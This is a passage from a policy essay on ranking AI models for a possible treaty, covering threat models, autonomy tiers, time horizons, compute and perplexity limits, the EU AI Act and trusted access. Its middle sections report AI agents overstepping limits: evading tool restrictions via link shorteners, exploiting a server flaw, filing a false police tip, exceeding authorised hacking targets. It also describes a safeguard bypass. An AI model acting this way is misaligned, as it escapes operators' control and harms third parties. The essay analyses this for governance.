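These rules keep weaker models out of the top tier, but they do less to separate the strongest ones. By late 2026 the two Astra models had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks, and the path had been tested. Rival developers' models will probably reach that level too as they catch up. Putting every frontier model in the top tier may still be correct, since all of them could be dangerous, but officials couldn't use the tier to identify the most dangerous one.

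### How much depends on the threat model

Small disagreements about the chance of completing each step of an attack can lead to large disagreements about whether the whole attack will succeed. Suppose an attack requires five independent steps. If the attacker has a 30 per cent chance of completing each one, the whole attack succeeds about once in 400 attempts (0.3⁵ = 0.24 per cent). If the chance at each step is 50 per cent, it succeeds about once in 32 (0.5⁵ = 3.1 per cent). Two teams of experts could each find their own figure reasonable and still reach results that differ thirteenfold.

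The cut-off for a credible path matters just as much. In this invented example, an assessor has found three ways in which one model could contribute to deaths:

| Path | Chance per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice uses a known poison in a building | 1 in 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| A trained biologist spreads a known virus | 1 in 2,000 | 20,000 | 10 |
| An expert creates a new virus | 1 in 100,000 | 5 million | 50 |

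With the same model and the same estimates, the worst credible harm depends on how likely a path must be to count as credible. If a path must have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance, the worst credible harm is 60 deaths, which is above California's threshold and far below OpenAI's. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, it is 20,000 deaths, which meets both thresholds. At 1 in a million, it is 5 million deaths.

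The first cut-off also discards the two paths that account for 99 per cent of the expected deaths. A very low cut-off avoids this but includes speculative scenarios, which brings back the original objection. Weighing likelihood together with severity would remove the need for a single cut-off, but it would require estimates for rare events that nobody has observed.

Legal wording sets the cut-off for how likely harm must be without giving a number. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares the Californian law with a version of New York's RAISE Act under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Few paths to a pandemic would be probable in the ordinary sense, though many could be foreseeable. If a treaty left such words undefined, each government would be tempted to choose the reading that suited its own companies.

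Someone also has to write the threat models. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders reviews and approves them, and SB 53 likewise leaves large developers to define their own thresholds. These companies know their AI models best, but they also benefit if a path to harm looks implausible. An international body could write common threat models instead, but it would have to update them as attackers, defences and AI models changed.

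Publishing those threat models could be dangerous, because an attacker could use a detailed path to a catastrophe as a plan. Western governments kept quiet about the Novichoks during the chemical treaty negotiations for a similar reason. OpenAI notes that researchers can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A treaty body would probably have to keep its most detailed threat models secret, so some members would have to accept a model's tier without seeing the full reasons.

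## Does autonomy or overall capability rank AI systems better?

A threat model covers one route to one kind of harm, so a treaty body would need many of them. Some proposals avoid this work by ranking whole AI systems. Officials would assess how independently a system can act, or how capable it is overall, instead of how much harm people could do by misusing each of its skills.

### Counting strong properties

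The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, sets out the clearest tiers of this kind in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). It rates each system as strong or weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence, then counts the strong ratings.

A system is strong in autonomy if it can perform multi-step tasks or take complex actions in the real world without much human oversight, as self-driving cars and trading bots do. It is strong in generality if it has many uses, does things its developers never specifically trained it for, and can learn new tasks. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

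| Tier | Trigger | Duty before training | Duty before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | No strong rating | None | None |
| RT1 | One strong rating | None | Safety audits by national authorities, including simulated attacks |
| RT2 | Two strong ratings | Register with the national authority | Authorities approve the company's estimate that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| RT3 | Three strong ratings | Get a safety and security plan approved | Authorities certify a formal proof that the system meets its specifications |
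| RT4 | Over 10²⁷ operations in training, or over 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The institute argues that danger grows as a system combines more of the three properties. A program that predicts protein shapes better than any biologist can't act on its predictions, and a trading bot can't design a virus. A system with all three properties could do most of what a person can, but faster and in many copies.

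The duties become much stricter with each tier. The institute compares RT2 to nuclear power, for which it says American regulators require a study that puts the yearly risk of a meltdown below one in a million. In RT3 a company must prove mathematically that people can control the system, that it resists misuse, and that nobody can remove its off switch.

RT4, the prohibited tier, covers any system above either compute limit, whatever its three ratings, until governments jointly agree to lift the cap. The limit of 10²⁰ operations a second equals about 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. The proposal doesn't specify whether to count one running copy of a model or all of them. If officials counted all of them, a model could enter the prohibited tier just by becoming popular, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention places fewer restrictions on chemicals with widespread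 legitimate uses.

### AlphaFold, o3 and a December 2026 agent

The institute itself puts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding program, in RT1 and OpenAI's o3 in RT2. Its examples also imply that GPT-4, which it considers general but neither autonomous nor expert, belongs in RT1. The last row below applies the same definitions to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
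|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | RT1 |
| GPT-4 | Weak | Strong | Weak | RT1 |
| o3 | Weak | Strong | Strong | RT2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Strong | Strong | Strong, on the o3 precedent | RT3 |

GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly strong in autonomy. In the British test described earlier, it broke into a hardened company network without human help. It is also at least as general as GPT-4.

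GPT-6.2 Astra's intelligence rating is open to dispute. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tried on the research group Epoch AI's own work met the group's standard for an employee. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above an earlier model on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. A strict official could therefore keep these models in RT2. But the institute rated o3 as strong in early 2025, partly because it could answer PhD-level science questions, and the newer models are far more capable. By that precedent, GPT-6.2 Astra belongs in RT3.

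Most other leading products probably belong there too, at least when companies sell them as agents. Any general model that reasons as well as o3 already has two strong ratings, and the ability to work unsupervised adds the third. The same model in a plain chat window might stay in RT2, but this is uncertain because the definition depends on what a system can do, and customers can often connect a chat model to agent software themselves.

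RT3 would in practice ban these products, because nobody can supply the required proof for a large neural network. The institute calls such networks "unverifiable" and hopes AI will soon write ordinary code that does the same work and that people can check. It also argues that narrower tools could deliver almost all the benefits people expect from general AI. This argument was easier to accept in February 2025, when few people relied on agents. By August 2026, as described earlier, agents at Anthropic were working far more hours than its employees.

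Under the chemical rule, greater usefulness moves an item towards lighter duties. The institute's count tends to move useful systems towards heavier ones, because customers pay for the independence, range and skill that it counts. It can also be too lenient with narrow tools. A specialised program that designs more transmissible viruses might be strong only in intelligence, so it would share RT1 with AlphaFold and GPT-4. Auditors might well notice the danger, but the tier would give them no reason to examine that program more closely than the other two.

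### Harm without a malicious user

The case for ranking by autonomy is that an independent system can cause harm nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes examples involving Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

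Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, but left the name and contact fields blank. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so a ranking by overall capability would have put Haiku 4.5 near the bottom of the company's models. It could interfere with a murder inquiry because it had live access to the web and nobody checked the form first.

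Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. It notified the agencies, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting access reduced what its models could do unsupervised but did not make them less capable.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September, which arose during hacking exercises. In those incidents, some models tried to stop the task, and none tried to hide what it had done. In a follow-up experiment, Anthropic edited the record of an exercise to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to attack anything.

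More capable models aren't reliably more likely to go beyond their authorised targets. OpenAI tested whether models would do this when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet GPT-6 Astra was far better at breaking into the British test network, so a ranking by ability would put it in the stricter tier. This is only one test, and OpenAI designed it itself, but it is a good reason to measure models' tendencies as well as their abilities.

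### Measuring autonomy by task length

The best-known measure related to autonomy is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, p, from the human time, t. Such a curve can take this form:

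p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here h is the time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. With those two points, k is about 0.8 and the curve predicts a 26 per cent chance of success on an eight-hour task. Officials who wanted a tier boundary would have to choose a success rate as well as a task length. An attacker might be satisfied with one success in four, even though a company wants an agent that rarely fails.

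A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task an agent can manage, not how long it works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The test tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can mark, and nearly all involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

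*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year. If a treaty set its top tier at a working month, frontier agents would reach it in about seven months. However, no model met the standard on work that required judgement.

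Researchers know the trend better than the horizon of any particular model. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual human testers could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a model's measured horizon were 40 hours, its true horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

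The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A tier boundary in hours would need regular recalibration, and METR has already had to add longer tasks because its previous set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

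### Autonomy as a design choice

Time horizons show what an agent can do without help, but a developer can still make a capable agent ask for permission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. It describes five levels by the user's role:

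| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction, but can't take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Approves important actions and helps when the agent gets stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the logs and can only switch the agent off |

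The essay describes one agent at all five levels of autonomy, with the same model, tools and request for a research report. At level 1, the user decides what to read and the agent suggests searches. At level 5, the agent produces the whole report by itself. The essay also separates autonomy from the power an agent gets from its tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator might run all day unsupervised and do little harm.

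If autonomy is a design choice, a treaty can't treat it as a fixed property of a model, the way it treats toxicity as a property of a chemical. The same model might run at level 2 in a hospital and level 5 in a test laboratory. The essay instead proposes autonomy certificates. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate with a particular model, set of tools and setting. If the developer added a tool that could alter a database, the agent would need a new certificate.

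Certificates would let customers keep a model's skills while someone supervises its riskier actions. But a lower autonomy level doesn't guarantee lower risk. The essay compares two agents trying to earn money, one that needs a single approval and one that needs none. If the user approves with a click, the risks are similar. People who approve many requests may also stop reading them.

In Anthropic's tests, the model found a way around the limits the company had placed on Claude's page-fetching tool. An agent can therefore act with more autonomy than its designer gave it, so a certificate would have to depend on how the agent behaves in tests as well as on its settings.

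The essay's proposed test begins with the agent working alone. If it fails to reach a set score, the testers let a user help a little more in each round until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. An agent that asks for advice because it would otherwise fail could get the same rating as one whose developer told it to ask. A change to the second agent's settings could move it to level 5, and if its model is open-weight, anyone who downloads the model could make that change.

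Difficulties like these may help explain why OpenAI left long-range autonomy as a research category in 2025 and still treats most of its newer loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

### Training compute

Compute is easier to measure than autonomy. The Future of Life Institute uses compute for RT4, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban any training above 10²⁴ operations. Both assume that a model's abilities depend closely on how much compute was used to train it.

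Anthropic's chief science officer weakened that assumption in December, when he reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*. Since Kaplan said only "most", the largest models may have used more.

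These Claude models used less than a tenth of the computation that triggers RT4, so that limit would not have stopped any of them. They would also fall outside California's SB 53 definition of a frontier model, which requires more than 10²⁶ training operations. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ might have stopped them, but it would also have stopped many older models that nobody considers especially dangerous.

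Inspection also becomes harder as training requires less compute. backslashN worries that clusters too small for a treaty to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models, if they can't already. Large data centres may still be good places to look for new capabilities, but the size of a training run is a poor guide to how dangerous the finished model is.

### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI's leaders proposed a different measure in November 2026. Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about text it has not seen. If p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, then:

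loss = the average of −ln p

perplexity = e^loss

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. Under the plan, labs would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

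OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code. The models' loss on that code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time they began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). By the formula above, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely fragments.

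One advantage of perplexity over a compute limit is that it reflects better training methods as well as bigger computers. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new rate, developers would reach a limit set 0.05 below their best result in about four months, instead of more than two years.

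Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Much of a model's skill at coding and science comes from this stage. The Rupture Brief and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, give figures from Kaplan's comparison, which uses Anthropic's internal capability index. A Chinese-language column, 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, adds GPT-4.5.

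| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also warns that labs facing a cap on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat to get its rewards.

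In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov, a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. The study covered 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If this also applied to the leading hosted models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The estimate is uncertain, with progress under a cap ranging from 35 to 75 per cent of its usual speed. The pattern might also change if labs could improve their models only through later training.

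Labs could also manipulate the measure. A model that never produced the letter Z could be very capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) use this example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* and expect subtler tricks. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal hidden abilities.

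Kaplan also objects that the companies' published figures aren't comparable, since each lab tests on its own code. This problem looks easier to solve. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could prepare a common set of test data fairly easily. Ivanov adjusted for differences in how models divide text into fragments, and got similar results with code, web pages and other text. The companies would still have to give someone access to their pretrained models. OpenAI doesn't name an outside verifier in its essays, while Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the labs.

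Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite its faults because they want AI development to slow down and think improving a flawed common standard would be easier than starting with none. They worry that labs would keep discovering better training methods under the limit and use them all at once if it ended. Their argument is reasonable for a policy meant to gain time. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so a tier based on perplexity would have treated them as nearly the same model.

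### Do these measures separate danger from usefulness?

Four hypothetical systems show where the measures disagree:

| System | Strong ratings | Compute and pretraining | Autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus-design tool operated by a scientist | One | Low | Low |
| Small general agent that submits web forms | Two or three | Low | High |
| Frontier chatbot | Two | High | Low |
| Frontier agent | Three | High | High |

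The virus-design tool has few legitimate users and could contribute to an epidemic, yet it ranks at or near the bottom on every measure. The frontier chatbot has a great many legitimate users and ranks high on compute and pretraining. Better general ability makes a model more useful to nurses, programmers and attackers alike, so limiting it restricts all of them. Such measures can help officials decide which new models to test first, or slow development while safety research catches up, but they can't identify which abilities need control.

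Autonomy separates danger from usefulness better than overall capability does, because developers can restrict some of a model's actions without reducing its knowledge. For example, a rule could let an agent read any public website but require a person's approval before it submits a form to the police. That rule would have stopped the false tip and barely inconvenienced ordinary users. It would not stop a poisoner who asks a chatbot for instructions and then carries them out personally.

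## Should rules attach to uses and users instead of capabilities?

A ranking of a chatbot's abilities doesn't help tell a toxicologist from a poisoner. Instead of listing capabilities, governments could regulate what people do with AI (use-based regulation) and also who gets the versions with fewer restrictions (trusted access). The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion is a rule about use, since it bans any toxic chemical that someone intends as a weapon.

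### The case for leaving capabilities unlisted

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how someone is using it. Their essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, appeared in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text of the email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to look at a file. The harm is in the file, which is never shown to the model. A developer could only be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email by stopping it from writing any emails.

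They make the same point about biology. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns ordinary laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of not helping. Propagandists can ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely mostly on defences where the attack happens, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also see an advantage in hosted models, because the developer can review an account's past requests. An investigator may have hundreds of requests and the attack itself as evidence, whereas a filter has to judge each request as it arrives.

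They allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally listed sexual images made without a person's consent as well, until a reader pointed out that a model can't know who has consented. They still think it's worthwhile for developers to block all such images, because the public loses much less from that than from a ban on emails. Blocking them all restricts a capability instead of a use. A developer can reasonably do the same with other skills that have few legitimate uses, such as designing more transmissible viruses.

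A reply from the same year, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, so a blanket rule for either is unhelpful. Later events support the reply on biology. The 2024 essay relied on dangerous information being easy to find and laboratory work being hard. By June 2026 Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough, partly because its models had improved at real scientific tasks. The essay's argument about phishing has held up better, since a phishing email still looks like any other email.

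### How the EU AI Act ranks uses

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and is the best-known law that ranks AI by use. It has four broad tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour, manipulating people in ways that harm them | Banned |
| High risk | Hiring, education, credit assessment, policing, critical infrastructure, medical devices | Risk management, records, human oversight, checks before sale |
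| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or with AI-made content |
| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | Almost none |

The same model can fall into several of the Act's tiers, depending on its use. A company has hardly any duties when it uses the model to draft a newsletter, but many when it uses it to rank job applicants. Popularity doesn't move a use to a lighter tier, so the Act avoids the main fault of the chemical ranking.

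Engineers have long assessed the safety of systems for particular uses. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how they assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, and calls this downstream safety. Upstream safety covers dangers that don't depend on one application, such as a model that can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

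The European Commission's original 2021 proposal dealt almost entirely with downstream uses. It assigned duties according to a system's intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and its developer may supply thousands of firms that each use it differently. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, lawmakers could see two gaps in the plan. A small firm that built a hiring tool on someone else's model would have been responsible for faults that only the model's developer could understand or fix. And a person who asked a chatbot for help with a pathogen would not have fallen under any of the high-risk categories, which covered uses such as hiring, teaching and lending.

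Lawmakers therefore added separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, and these began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document their models, give information to the firms that build on them, and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Code of Practice discussed earlier is one way to comply.

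So a law designed to rank uses now also ranks models by their power. This is good evidence that rules on use are not enough for general-purpose AI, because the lawmakers who added the ranking of models had started out committed to ranking uses.

It is too early to tell how well the ranking of uses works, because most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines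 before the rules applied.

The Omnibus also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and added new bans. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Narayanan and Kapoor had to reconsider this case. The ban depends on consent, which a model can't detect, so a company has to check consent another way or block the images altogether.

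### One model under two names

Trusted access separates users whom a filter would treat the same. A developer checks who an organisation is and what it does, then gives it a less restricted version of the model than the public gets.

Anthropic sells its most capable model in this way. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states. They differ in their safeguards and in who may use them:

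| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone | Vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences |
| How they get it | Ordinary account | Application to a verification programme |
| Safeguards | Strong limits on cybersecurity and biology | Fewer limits in the user's field |
| Price per million input tokens | $8 | $8 |

The arrangement began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Smaller AI systems called classifiers ran alongside Fable 5 and checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. When they flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and other organisations that defend important software.

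Anthropic also planned to match the safeguards to the user's work. Approved biologists would get the model without its biology and chemistry filters but with its cybersecurity filters. A vaccine laboratory could then ask about viruses without also getting help to break into a network. A treaty could use a similar arrangement, as the chemical treaty does with its approved sites.

If officials using a schedule of capabilities tested the model behind both Fable and Mythos with its safeguards off, they would put the two products in the same tier, even though a stranger can open an account for one and not the other. Trusted access also handles exploits better than narrow wording does, because an identity check can often distinguish a penetration tester from a criminal.

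Vetting has drawbacks. Anthropic's programmes accept organisations, which disadvantages independent researchers and students who find software flaws in their spare time. The company also decides for itself who qualifies, and it has reasons to favour large customers. Someone still has to measure capabilities, because a developer that never tested its models wouldn't know which ones needed a restricted version.

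### The order of June 2026

Three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government imposed a much cruder rule on users. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards, prompting it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both Sacks's account and Anthropic's, in which the bypass was narrow and the flaws were minor and already known.

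On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were abroad or in the United States. The order cited national security and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official later confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

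The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so the company shut both models down for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to every company, hardly any could release a new frontier model.

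On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI confirmed that its new GPT-5.6 models would go first to a limited number of federally vetted organisations, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. By that measure, the bypass gave an attacker almost no uplift. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

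The order was poorly matched to the danger because it shut out Anthropic's vetted partners abroad but, as written, would have let an unvetted American keep access. A rule about users can be only as precise as the identity checks in place when it takes effect. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, noted that the shutdown hurt the people who defend networks and angered Europeans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed controls based on AI users' nationality.

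The rules that followed are hard to assess. An executive order from early June had ruled out mandatory licensing but set up a government benchmark to measure when a model crosses a dangerous threshold (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*). In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for the most capable models but didn't publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). By mid-October outsiders still didn't know which models it covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

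### Is the use of a hosted model an export?

American export controls rely mainly on a list that gives each controlled item a classification number. When a company ships a controlled machine to another country, officials can look up the number to see whether the shipment needs a licence. It is much less clear what a company exports when a computer in Virginia answers a question typed by someone in Toronto.

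In January 2025 the Biden administration added an entry to the list for the weights of certain advanced models, excluding any model whose weights were public, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the rule. When Commerce wanted to act against Fable 5 a year later, it had no suitable entry to use.

Commerce sent an "is-informed" letter instead, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from a few countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted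 foreigners of every nationality.

Rozenshtein, who considered the government's authority "plausible", separates three things the government might have meant to control. The first is the weights, which are the item itself and fit export law best. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would mainly have affected foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

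Commerce might also have meant the models' answers. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so code for a cyberattack could arguably count. The Harvard essay replies that the letter, which named the two models, did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help with.

That leaves access to the running model. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service, not an export, in several opinions since 2009, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to change this by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let Commerce control a foreign person's use of a listed item over the internet, which suggests that existing law does not already cover such use.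 It then went to a Senate committee, according to Latham & Watkins.

For foreigners inside the United States, the dispute is about what counts as a "release". Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as an export to that person's home country. Commerce could argue that using a model amounts to release, because a rival who collects enough answers can train a copy, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares model use with ordinary software, where giving a foreigner the running version of a program doesn't count as a release, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it. Commerce also decided in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release.

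The Harvard argument is the more convincing reading of the rules as they stood, but no court decided the matter. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian developers had lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June. It argued that no classification covers models hosted in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The case ended once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

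An AI treaty would run into the same difficulty if it copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade rules. Those rules suit a drum of thiodiglycol, which crosses a border once and has a known destination. Its drafters would have to define providing access as a separate activity and decide whether the rule depends on a user's nationality, location or employer.

### A million requests and one attacker

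Suppose one request in a million is malicious, and a filter catches 99 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest ones. Out of a million requests, the filter will flag about 1,000 honest ones and, almost always, the single malicious one, so nearly every flag will point to an innocent person.

The general formula is:

false alarms per true alarm = f(1 − b) / (s × b)

Here b is the share of requests that are malicious (the base rate), s is the share of malicious requests that the filter catches, and f is the share of honest requests that it wrongly flags. In this example the result is about 1,010. A filter that caught every malicious request would only bring it down to 1,000, so the catch rate hardly matters. The other two numbers matter a great deal:

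| Malicious requests | Honest requests flagged | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,010 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 101 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

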